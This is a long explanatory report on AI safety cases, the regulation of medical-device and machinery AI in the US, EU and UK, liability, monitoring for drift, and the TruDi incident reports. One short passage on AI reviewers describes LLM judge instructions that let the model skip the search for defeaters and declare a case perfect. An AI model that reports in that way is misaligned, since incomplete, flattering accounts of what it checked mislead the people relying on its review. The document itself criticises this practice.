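The main criticisms of safety cases are older than the current wave of AI. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias, poor treatment of confidence and uncertainty, a lack of guidance on building good arguments, and dependence on the culture of regulation. The AMLAS templates help with the lack of guidance, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

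Confirmation bias is a particular danger because the company that writes the safety case usually wants to sell the product, so it tends to look for evidence that the system is safe. One remedy is to have an independent person try to defeat the case. Engineers call a specific reason to doubt a claim, such as the missing trials in heavy rain, a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides general templates for defeaters that reviewers can adapt.

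Looking for defeaters can itself become superficial. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a systematic process, the search depends on each reviewer's expertise and can suffer from the same confirmation bias. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each defeater, with the reason for raising it, the assumptions behind it and its possible impact. For the excavator, the card would include the team's assumption that rain affects crouching and standing people equally. The record is most useful when someone dismisses a defeater, because a later reviewer can check why.

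Confidence is harder to deal with. If a team is 95% confident in each of five independent sub-claims, it should be only about 77% confident that all five are true. But figures like 95% are often judgements, and *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate them to make a case look rigorous. Assurance 2.0, a method that *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies to AI, requires the team to refute or mitigate each defeater, or else record it openly as a residual doubt. Its users set their own thresholds for acceptable confidence, so two teams could still reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

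Evidence gathered while a system is in use can also raise or lower confidence in its safety argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) tries this with a detector of traffic cones in a driving simulator. The simulator supplies the true position of every cone, so the software can count the detector's errors as they happen. An excavator has no such source of correct answers, so a contractor would need people to label a sample of the machine's video.

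Teams also often write the argument after they have fixed the design. If they discover while writing it that mud can block the only camera, adding a radar may be too expensive, and they may settle for a warning in the manual. Both York methods therefore run alongside development, and the NHS supplement advises engineers, clinicians and safety specialists to agree on requirements early. A buyer can ask for dated drafts and an example of a design change that the safety case prompted. If the supplier has no such example, it probably wrote the case at the end.

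These replies are sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly argument and worked examples. None of the work described here compares accident rates with and without a safety case.

### General AI models and AI-written analysis

General AI models make a safety case harder to write. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that developers discover some of these models' abilities only after training, and that many tasks have no agreed correct answer to test against. A supplier may also update a model in ways the user can't control. If a hospital used a commercial language model to search discharge letters for leaks, an update could suddenly make its safety case out of date.

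The researchers propose reusable templates that link claims to results from ongoing tests. For tasks without a correct answer, they compare the AI's risk with that of the existing process. Their example is a government system for evaluating tenders, which is weak evidence that the approach would work for decisions that can injure someone.

Teams have also begun to use AI to review safety cases and to write the analysis behind them. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) gives language models instructions for finding flaws and defeaters in a case. If the model finds no issues, the instructions let it skip the search for defeaters and explain why the case is perfect. A reviewer who finds nothing should report what they checked, because the text can omit a hazard without showing any visible flaw.

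AI-written hazard analysis is still unreliable. Siddique cites one study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA, and another in which only 19% to 37% of AI-generated hazard scenarios were valid. The larger danger is a plausible list that stops people from looking further. Siddique's theoretical model compares four ways of working, assuming that an analyst alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI alone finds 65%:

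| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| AI writes the analysis, then an analyst reviews it | 68% |
| AI only formats the analysis and checks it against standards | 84% |
| Three analysts and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| An analyst works first, then the AI suggests additions | 90% |

These percentages come from illustrative assumptions, not measurements. By the same formula, three analysts working without AI would also find about 88%, so the AI adds almost nothing in that arrangement. The 68% and 90% figures are not quite comparable, because only the 68% includes a 40% cut in the analyst's time, made by managers because the AI is fast. With the same cut, the last arrangement would find only about 67%. Giving people enough time to think may therefore matter as much as who goes first.

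A finished hazard table doesn't show how people produced it, so an assessor should ask who wrote the first draft, how long people spent on it, and which hazards they had listed before seeing the AI's suggestions.

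## Legal requirements before sale and use

A safety case sets out why a system is safe enough, and the law determines who must examine the evidence before the system goes on sale. For the stoma AI, this is usually a regulator or an authorised outside body. For the excavator camera, the employer that uses it has had most of the legal responsibility, although EU law will require more of some makers from January 2027.

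### When decision support counts as a medical device in the United States

Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision support from medical device regulation. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
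4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

An overlay that marks nerves on surgical video fails the first condition, so it is a device. The Swedish leak score could plausibly meet all four, because a surgeon can check its three factors by hand. The stoma AI works from patient records, so it may meet the first three. The fourth is harder to meet, because a list of the most influential inputs doesn't let a surgeon retrace how a complex model combined them.

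In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on the exemption. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions. It is still unclear whether a surgeon can independently review a predicted leak risk of 8%, so the maker should get the FDA's view in writing before relying on the exemption.

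Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues point out in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery* that the FDA has not evaluated or authorised general commercial AI systems as clinical decision support. A hospital therefore cannot avoid the question of authorisation by asking a general chatbot for a risk estimate.

### Clearance by comparison with an earlier device

Most moderate-risk devices reach the US market through the 510(k) procedure. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, meaning it has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. The technology may differ, as long as the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. If no suitable earlier device exists, the maker of a low- or moderate-risk product can ask the FDA to create a new category through the De Novo route. The highest-risk devices need premarket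 approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

If the stoma AI counts as a device and no cleared product predicts leaks for the same purpose, De Novo is the likely route. The FDA can ask for clinical data under any of the three routes, but often accepts tests on stored records or images.

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, reports that FDA rules do not require testing on patients for most AI devices coming to market. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers instead cite earlier devices that had no AI. He doubts that the FDA's traditional approach can ensure that AI devices are safe and effective.

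The investigation also cites a study that linked 60 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Of the recalls, 43% came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that some faults escape review, but a recall may only correct software that hasn't hurt anyone. The figure also doesn't show how many of these faults a patient trial would have found.

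The criticism is stronger for some products than for others. If a new overlay does the same job as a cleared one, testing it on video from unfamiliar hospitals can resolve many of the safety questions. But stored records cannot show whether the stoma AI will improve surgeons' decisions, so a hospital should ask for evidence about patients' outcomes even if the FDA did not.

### Change control plans

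A cleared model may need to change, for example because a hospital's leak rate differs from the rate in the training data. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new FDA submission. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker agree on some changes with the FDA in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022.

The FDA expects a plan to describe the changes, explain how the maker will test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. For the stoma AI, one entry might read as follows:

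| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Adjust the offset and slope of the predicted risks for one hospital, without retraining the model |
| Test | On later patients not used for the adjustment, predicted and observed leaks agree within a stated margin, and the miss rate stays within its limit |
| Introduction | Run the new version silently beside the old one, then tell surgeons what changed |
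| Assessment | The adjustment may move patients across the threshold, so the team reviews everyone whose recommendation changes |
| If the test fails | Keep the old version |

The plan cannot cover a change to the product's intended use, so the maker would need a new submission to predict leaks after colon operations too. A promise to "retrain the model when performance falls" is too vague, because a reviewer cannot judge a change without knowing its limits and pass marks.

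### Cuts to the FDA's AI reviewers

How much assurance a clearance gives also depends on the people who review the evidence. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency has become less able to handle the growing number of AI devices. One unit that assessed them had grown to about 40 people by early 2025, but about 15 then left, through layoffs or by choice, during the Trump administration's cost-cutting. A second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff.

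A former employee said the scientists had tried to "break" the models by testing them in varied clinical situations and checking whether performance declined over time. Two former employees said the workload had since nearly doubled for some reviewers. One former reviewer said people are more likely to miss things when they don't have enough resources.

Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the FDA's parent department, the US Department of Health and Human Services, replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and continues to recruit experts in digital health and AI.

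Both accounts can be true, because a regulator can keep its standards and still have less time to apply them. Tuoi Tre News gives no example of an unsafe device that the FDA cleared because of the cuts. Still, a hospital has good reason to read the test report rather than assume that a reviewer looked for every weakness.

### US workplace and mine safety law

No US agency approves an excavator camera before a construction company can buy it. The employer has the main legal duties. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces this duty and sets more specific rules.

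One OSHA construction rule forbids reversing earth-moving equipment when the operator's rear view is obstructed, unless the machine sounds a reversing alarm or a worker signals that the way is clear. The rule does not mention AI detection, so a contractor who fits a camera that alerts only the operator should keep the alarm or the signaller. The rule does not cover the machine's swing, so the general duty applies there.

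Mines have a separate regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). At surface metal and non-metal mines, a machine with an obstructed rear view must have a reversing alarm or an observer. The alarm may be a "discriminating" one, which covers the hidden area and sounds only when it senses something there. An AI detector might qualify, but the mine would have to show that it covers the whole area. Since 2024, mines have also needed a written safety programme for mobile equipment on the surface, and the programme must include evaluating new safety technology.

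Underground coal mines face the strictest rule. Most continuous mining machines, which cut coal from the seam, must have a proximity system that, when the machine is moving from place to place, stops it before it touches a miner. If the system malfunctions, it must generally prevent the machine from moving. MSHA's rule specifies what the system must achieve, so a camera that only warned the operator would not comply. US law has no equivalent rule for excavators on building sites.

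### Medical devices under EU law

In the European Union, the stoma AI falls under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

Because a wrongly omitted stoma can lead to another operation or death, the maker should expect at least class IIb, and an assessor could argue for class III. For classes IIa, IIb and III, the maker needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Every class requires a clinical evaluation, and class III normally also requires a clinical investigation, which is a trial in patients.

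The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and that product needs outside assessment. The stoma AI qualifies, so its maker will have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, design for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. The notified body can check these requirements in the same assessment as the medical ones.

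The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. The deadline for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is 2 August 2028.

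The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also lets the European Commission limit AI Act requirements where product law already gives equal protection, so makers may end up with fewer duties. Until the Commission does this, a maker can't assume that its medical file will cover all the AI Act's requirements.

From August 2028 the hospital must also follow the system's instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign competent people to oversee it. The amended Act already requires organisations that use AI to support their staff's understanding of it. The earlier version was harder to meet because it required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

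### Machines under EU law

The excavator camera is covered by the Machinery Directive of 2006 until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027. Under the directive, a device that detects people is a safety component if its maker sells it separately. The maker can assess such a device itself only if it follows harmonised standards (standards the EU has recognised for this purpose) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, the maker must involve an outside body.

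The new regulation keeps this rule and adds a stricter one for machine learning. It makes outside assessment compulsory for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An outside body must also assess such a system when an excavator maker builds it into the machine, but it need not assess the rest of the excavator.

Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned from examples but stays fixed after sale. The answer matters more for some cameras than for others:

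| Camera that triggers a stop | If a fixed model counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately | Outside assessment | Outside assessment, unless harmonised standards cover it fully |
| Built in by the excavator maker | Outside assessment of the camera system | The maker can assess it alone |

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says no harmonised standards under the new regulation yet deal with AI. A separately sold camera therefore probably needs outside assessment on either reading, while a built-in one might not. A contractor should ask for an independent report in both cases, because the worker behind the machine faces the same danger whoever fitted the camera.

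The amendment also moved machinery out of the main part of the AI Act. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements include risk management, quality systems, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Until the Commission adds them, makers still have to meet the regulation's general safety requirements. Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology to limit their liability.

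The list of requirements to transfer leaves out the AI Act's duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, so contractors will depend mainly on workplace law. EU law requires employers to provide equipment suited to the work, and devices that improve the driver's view if the direct view is inadequate.

The amendment also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The maker's stated purpose decides whether a system has a safety function, and systems meant only for "user assistance" or convenience do not have one. If the brochure for a warning camera promises to prevent people from being struck, its stated purpose is safety, even if the supplier sells it as a convenience.

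Under the new regulation, anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the maker's duties, which can include a contractor that adds a camera to an old excavator. A camera that only shows images on a screen is unlikely to count as a substantial modification. Connecting it to the swing control could count if the original maker did not plan for the change and it creates a new hazard, such as a sudden stop with a hanging load, that requires changes to the machine's safety controls.

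### The United Kingdom's rules and the National Commission

Great Britain regulates the stoma AI under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which follow older European rules. (Northern Ireland follows EU product law.) The maker must document evidence that the product meets essential requirements. In 2025 the government considered that these requirements already cover the risks of bias and of poor performance in new settings, according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025).

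The older rules put much software in class I, the lowest, for which makers declare compliance themselves. The same stoma AI could therefore need review by a notified body in France but only a declaration and registration in England. An English hospital should check the class before treating registration as proof that anyone but the maker has examined the model.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, set up a National Commission in 2025 to advise on reform. It made 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October, as MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records. But the Commission is only an advisory body, and acceptance does not change the law. These recommendations would affect makers and hospitals most:

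| Recommendation | What would change | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New classification rules | Some makers that now declare class I compliance would need outside review | Consultation due to begin in 2027 |
| Changes agreed in advance | A maker could update a model within an approved plan | Draft guidance due by the end of the month |
| Staged authorisation | Hospitals that are ready could use a promising tool earlier, under close supervision | Government is exploring it |
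| Monitoring throughout a device's life | Makers would report performance more regularly | Trials beginning in the MHRA's test programme, AI Airlock |
| Clearer contracts | Maker and hospital would write down who controls each risk | Accepted, not yet law |
| AI readiness | Hospitals would assess their own skills and governance, using a national toolbox | Accepted, not yet law |
| Stronger enforcement | Makers that break the rules could face fines | Accepted, not yet law |

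The details come from HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* and Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). Patient Safety Learning expects a full timetable by spring 2027. The Commission also wants the MHRA to guide makers on human factors during design and testing. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, welcomes this in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). Such guidance could help with the stoma AI, whose safety depends on surgeons noticing when a prediction does not apply.

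Staged authorisation resembles the gradual introduction described earlier, and the MHRA compares it to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. But the supervision requires staff. In the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, says the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to do this at scale.

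Hospitals can write better contracts without waiting for legislation. A contract for the stoma AI could require the maker to notify the hospital of every update, and the hospital to report every missing prediction. NHS hospitals in England must also meet the clinical safety standard DCB0160.

The Commission's work does not cover excavators. Their makers follow the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which are based on the EU directive. Employers must, as far as is reasonably practicable, protect workers and other people from the risks of their work, and provide devices to improve a driver's view where the direct view is inadequate. Neither duty specifically requires an AI camera, but as these cameras become cheaper and better, a contractor may find it harder to justify relying only on mirrors to cover a large blind area.

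### Who may be liable when a surgeon follows or overrides the AI

A patient who sues a surgeon for negligence generally has to show that the surgeon caused harm by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent surgeon would have done in similar circumstances. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that AI complicates this, because a surgeon might be negligent for following a flawed recommendation or for ignoring a sound one.

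Suppose the stoma AI predicts a 3% risk, the surgeon leaves out the stoma, and the patient has a leak. Several parties could be responsible, depending on the cause:

- If the patient had bled more than the intended use allows, the surgeon should have disregarded the prediction.
- If the hospital connected the software to the wrong blood test, or gave the surgeon no training, the hospital may be at fault.
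- If the model had a fault that the maker should have found, the patient may have a claim against the maker.
- If the prediction was sound, the patient may simply have been one of the three in 100, and nobody need have been negligent.

Overriding the AI is not negligent in itself. A surgeon who makes a stoma despite a low risk score may have felt that the join was under tension, which the model cannot detect. The surgeon's defence is much stronger if they recorded the reason at the time. Hospitals should also ask for a short reason when surgeons follow a surprising recommendation, because asking only about overrides gives surgeons another incentive to agree with the software.

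Patients should also know how the AI affects their care. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that surgeons explain its role, its particular risks, how they check its advice and what the alternatives are. For the stoma AI, a surgeon might tell the patient that the score favours leaving out the stoma, that the AI misses some leaks, and that the patient can still choose to have a stoma.

Makers of FDA-cleared devices can still face injury claims under state law. The US Supreme Court has held that full premarket approval blocks many of these claims, but that 510(k) clearance generally does not. Two pending lawsuits in Texas allege that AI in a sinus navigation system contributed to patients' strokes. The companies involved deny the allegation.

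The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the person has shown to be likely. This would help a patient who cannot examine an AI model's weights.

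The UK's product liability law dates from 1987 and covers "goods", so it is unclear whether it applies to software sold on its own. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, was disappointed that the National Commission made no specific recommendation on updating it, but welcomed the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for faults they could not control. Medical Protection has a financial interest in moving liability away from doctors, but the argument is sound where a surgeon had no practical way to detect the error.

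### Who may be liable when an operator follows or overrides the camera

An excavator operator has even less time than a surgeon to examine a system's output. If the excavator's camera gives no alert and the operator swings into a worker, investigators will ask whether the operator should have looked anyway and why the worker was within reach. The employer usually carries the main legal responsibility, even when the machine has a camera, because it chose the machine, the barriers and the pace of work.

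In the US, an injured employee usually receives workers' compensation and cannot sue the employer for negligence. The employee may still be able to sue the company that made the camera or the excavator. OSHA can fine the employer but not the operator.

British law can hold both the operator and the employer responsible. The operator must take reasonable care of other people, and nobody may intentionally or recklessly interfere with equipment provided for safety, so an operator who muted the stop to work faster could face prosecution. An employer that knew about the muting and did nothing could also be prosecuted, because it has to prove that it did what was reasonably practicable. Logs of muting can protect workers, but they are also evidence of what the employer knew.

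Sometimes the override is correct, as when rescuers need to move a bucket that has pinned someone. The contractor should list such cases in advance and name the people who may authorise them, so that an operator does not have to break a site rule to help with a rescue.

### The requirements compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026. For the excavator, it assumes a camera that can trigger a stop.

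| Jurisdiction and system | Approval route | Evidence demanded | Duties of the user organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, stoma AI | Exempt if it meets all four conditions, otherwise usually 510(k) or De Novo | Equivalence to an earlier device, or evidence of safety for a new type, often without a patient trial | If it is a device, report deaths and serious injuries linked to it |
| US, excavator camera | None before sale | None set for building sites | Control recognised hazards, and keep a reversing alarm or signaller where the rear view is obstructed |
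| EU, stoma AI | Notified body, with AI Act requirements added from 2 August 2028 | Clinical evaluation, and normally a clinical investigation if class III | Support staff's understanding of AI now, and oversee, monitor and keep logs from August 2028 |
| EU, excavator camera | Machinery Directive until 20 January 2027, then the Machinery Regulation, with outside assessment in some cases | Risk assessment and technical file, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 | Provide suitable equipment and adequate visibility, and check whether a retrofit makes the contractor the maker |
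| Great Britain, stoma AI | Maker's own declaration if class I, otherwise an outside body | Documents showing that it meets the essential requirements | In the English NHS, manage clinical risks under DCB0160 |
| Great Britain, excavator camera | Maker's own declaration, or an outside body for some separately sold devices | Risk assessment and technical file | Protect workers and the public, and improve the driver's view, as far as is reasonably practicable |

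## Monitoring, investigating incidents and managing updates

Approval before sale depends on tests of one version of an AI system under the conditions of the time. Laboratories then replace equipment, contractors move to new sites and makers release updates. Many hospitals are poorly equipped to notice how these changes affect the system. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024. Most of those had no continuous check for drift in the data or the model's performance.

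### What to record from the first day

Nobody can reconstruct a year later what a screen showed during one operation, so the records have to start with the first use:

| Record | Stoma AI | Excavator camera with automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Every value the model used, with its units, and any missing results | Video, weather and the daily lens check |
| Output | Predicted risk, and when it reached the surgeon | Detections, alerts and stops |
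| Version | Model, threshold and any recalibration | The same, plus the camera's position |
| Decision | Stoma or no stoma, and the surgeon's own estimate | Whether the operator stopped, slowed or carried on |
| Outcome | Leaks, stoma complications and reversals | Whether the machine stopped in time |
| Overrides | The surgeon's reason | Who muted the system, for how long and why |
| Near misses | A wrong weight that a nurse corrected before surgery | A person within reach of a moving bucket who escaped injury |

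A log that saves video only when the camera raises an alert leaves out every person the camera missed. For software that reports X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests finding such misses by having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI called normal. The paper also warns against relying on incident reports, because people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

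A contractor can review random footage in the same way, but the sample has to be large enough. If the camera misses 40 people a month and reviewers watch 5% of the footage, they will see an average of two misses a month, but none in about 13% of months.

### Watching for drift

Input data are available immediately, whereas a leak may take weeks to appear. One common measure of input drift is the population stability index (PSI). The team divides an input into bands, compares the share of patients in each band with the share in an earlier period, and adds up the results:

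PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives a population stability index (PSI) of 0.25 as an example alert threshold. If the share of patients with no calcium result rises from 2% to 15%, the PSI is 0.28 and the team gets an alert. If the share who had radiotherapy falls from 50% to 30%, the PSI is only 0.17 and there is no alert, even though radiotherapy affects the risk of a leak. The PSI doesn't measure how much an input matters, so the team should set lower thresholds for the most important inputs.

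*Validation is not enough* examines four clinical AI systems after their introduction. Their performance declined gradually, and the decline often appeared first in calibration. It also tended to accompany missing data and delays, which software can easily count. The researchers present the work as a conceptual contribution, not a definitive evaluation, so it gives hospitals a reason to watch these signals but does not show how often models decline.

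A team can check calibration by comparing predicted and observed leaks among recent patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes one system that does this continuously and another that estimates calibration from patterns such as the average risk score, without using outcomes. The second system gives an earlier warning, but it could not detect a drop in leaks caused by a new stapler if the kinds of patients stayed the same.

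Using the AI can also upset its calibration. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) notes that drift may get worse as clinicians change their behaviour in response to a model. In the earlier silent-running example, stomas cut the leak rate from a correctly predicted 15% to about 5%. If a statistician recalibrated the model to that result, it would predict a risk of about 5%. Surgeons might then leave out the stomas, and the leak rate would return to 15%. Calibration checks therefore have to account for which patients had a stoma.

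### Why hospitals must pool their leak data

In the stoma trial, 2.4% of patients in the AI arm had a leak. Suppose a hospital's normal rate is 2.5%, and it investigates if it sees six or more leaks in 100 operations. The chance of exactly k leaks in n operations, each with a leak risk of p, is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients from n. With p at 2.5%, the chances of zero to five leaks add up to 96%, so six or more occur by chance about 4% of the time. If the true rate doubles to 5%, the hospital will see six or more only about 38% of the time. It is more likely to miss the doubling than to notice it. Investigating at five leaks would raise the chance of detection to 56%, but false alarms would rise to 11%.

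More operations help far more than a lower threshold:

| Operations | Leaks expected at 2.5% | Investigate at | False alarms | Chance of detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 6 | 4% | 38% |
| 300 | 7.5 | 13 | 4% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 25 | 35 | 3% | 99% |

A hospital doing 100 of these operations a year would need ten years to reach 1,000. Ten such hospitals would need one year, provided they use the same model version and the same definition of a leak.

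Pooling works best for faults that affect every hospital, such as a bad update. If the rate doubled at only one of the ten hospitals, the pooled alarm would sound about 9% of the time. Each hospital should therefore also keep its own count and review the chart of every patient who has a leak after a low prediction.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is updated after each operation rather than at the end of the year. To detect a doubling of the leak rate from 2.5% to 5%, the statistician adds ln(0.05/0.025), or 0.69, to a running total for each leak and subtracts 0.026 for each operation without one. The total cannot fall below zero. It takes about 27 operations without a leak to offset one leak, so several leaks close together push the total towards the alarm threshold.

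A strict threshold delays the alarm. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a CUSUM chart that tracked a gap in model performance between patients with different types of insurance. The researchers deliberately introduced drift in 48 runs. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms to less than a fifth, but the chart detected the drift in 38 runs instead of 41. When it detected the drift, the average number of patients scored before the alarm rose from about 1,800 to 3,400. A hospital doing 100 rectal cancer operations a year would take 18 years to treat 1,800 patients.

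### Who can switch the system off

An alarm helps only if someone has the authority to act on it. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that monitoring have a clear owner and "stop rules". According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, the possible responses range from reviewing, recalibrating or retraining the system to restricting or withdrawing it, depending on the risk.

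A hospital could allow the head of colorectal surgery, or a named deputy, to suspend the stoma AI immediately without asking a committee. Restarting it should require a second person who had no part in building or buying it. After a false alarm, the hospital would then be without the predictions for only a few days.

Switching off the excavator's camera leaves the machine able to swing without a protection the operator may have come to depend on. The site manager should therefore have authority over the whole machine. If the camera is unreliable, the manager should park the excavator or post a spotter who can stop it.

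### The TruDi sinus navigation system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the device in 2021, about three years after it went on sale. According to the Reuters investigation of February 2026, carried by Tuoi Tre News, the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports about the device before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has since received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

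The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allege that TruDi misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. Fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued in Texas. One suit claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it to TruDi.

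Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Integra also says no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, has since added both cases, as *Incident 1436* (2026) in March and *Incident 1528* (2026) in June. Neither entry lists an outcome.

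The jump from eight reports to 100 cannot show that the AI caused harm. Reports per year rose roughly ninefold, but the published figures do not include the number of operations. If the eight reports came from 10,000 operations and the 100 from 125,000, the rate per operation did not change. The FDA also warns that reports often lack detail and that it may receive several about one incident. Publicity could also inflate later counts, since the law firm Morgan & Morgan now advertises to patients with complications after this kind of surgery.

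Reviewing each incident report can change the number of failures attributed to a device. Reuters also found at least 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying data. But it declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

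TruDi can also show the wrong position for reasons unrelated to AI. Acclarent describes the AI's job as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating a path between two points, which is different from tracking an instrument. Three recalls concerned tracking or accuracy:

- In September 2023 Acclarent recalled a software version that showed the tip of one scraping instrument in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change".
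- In July 2024 Integra recalled 265 suction instruments because of incorrect calibration, according to RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024).
- In October 2025 it recalled 1,198 adapters, because some combinations of adapter and patient tracker might not be accurate enough, as RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) records.

AI is not among the stated reasons, but this does not rule it out as a factor in the two stroke cases, because no published record links these faults to those operations.

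### Finding the cause of an incident

An investigator with good logs can often learn more from one case than from a hundred brief reports:

1. Make people safe, then save the logs, the video and the installed software before anyone restarts or updates the system.
2. Build a timeline of what the system showed, what the person saw and what they did.
3. Run the recorded inputs through the same version again. If it now gives a correct output, the fault may lie in the display, the timing or the hardware.
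4. Run them through the previous version, or with the AI feature turned off. If the same error appears, the new AI is unlikely to be its cause.
5. Search the stored records for the same error in cases where nobody came to harm.

For TruDi, investigators would need the tracked position, the displayed position and a record of which AI features were on. They could compare the two positions with a scan taken after surgery showing where the injury was. Comparing injury rates with and without the AI would also help, but if one operation in 10,000 caused a serious injury, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 235,000 operations in each group.

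Patients may struggle to get such records. Before deciding whether to sue, one of the two stroke patients asked for Acclarent's documents and testimony to find out whether the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves or the device was responsible (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, Walker, 2024). Her lawyer said the surgeon's records showed he did not know he was near the artery, while the monitoring company had indicated that everything seemed to be working. The appeals court refused the request because she had not shown that its benefit outweighed the burden on Acclarent. It did not decide what caused the stroke. A hospital can avoid depending on the maker by writing access to complete logs into the purchase contract.

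### What recalls add

A recall is firmer evidence of a fault than a report, because it means a company has decided that its product needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's recall records. It found that 60 devices (6.3%) had 182 recalls in total, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The recall figures that Reuters cited come from this study.

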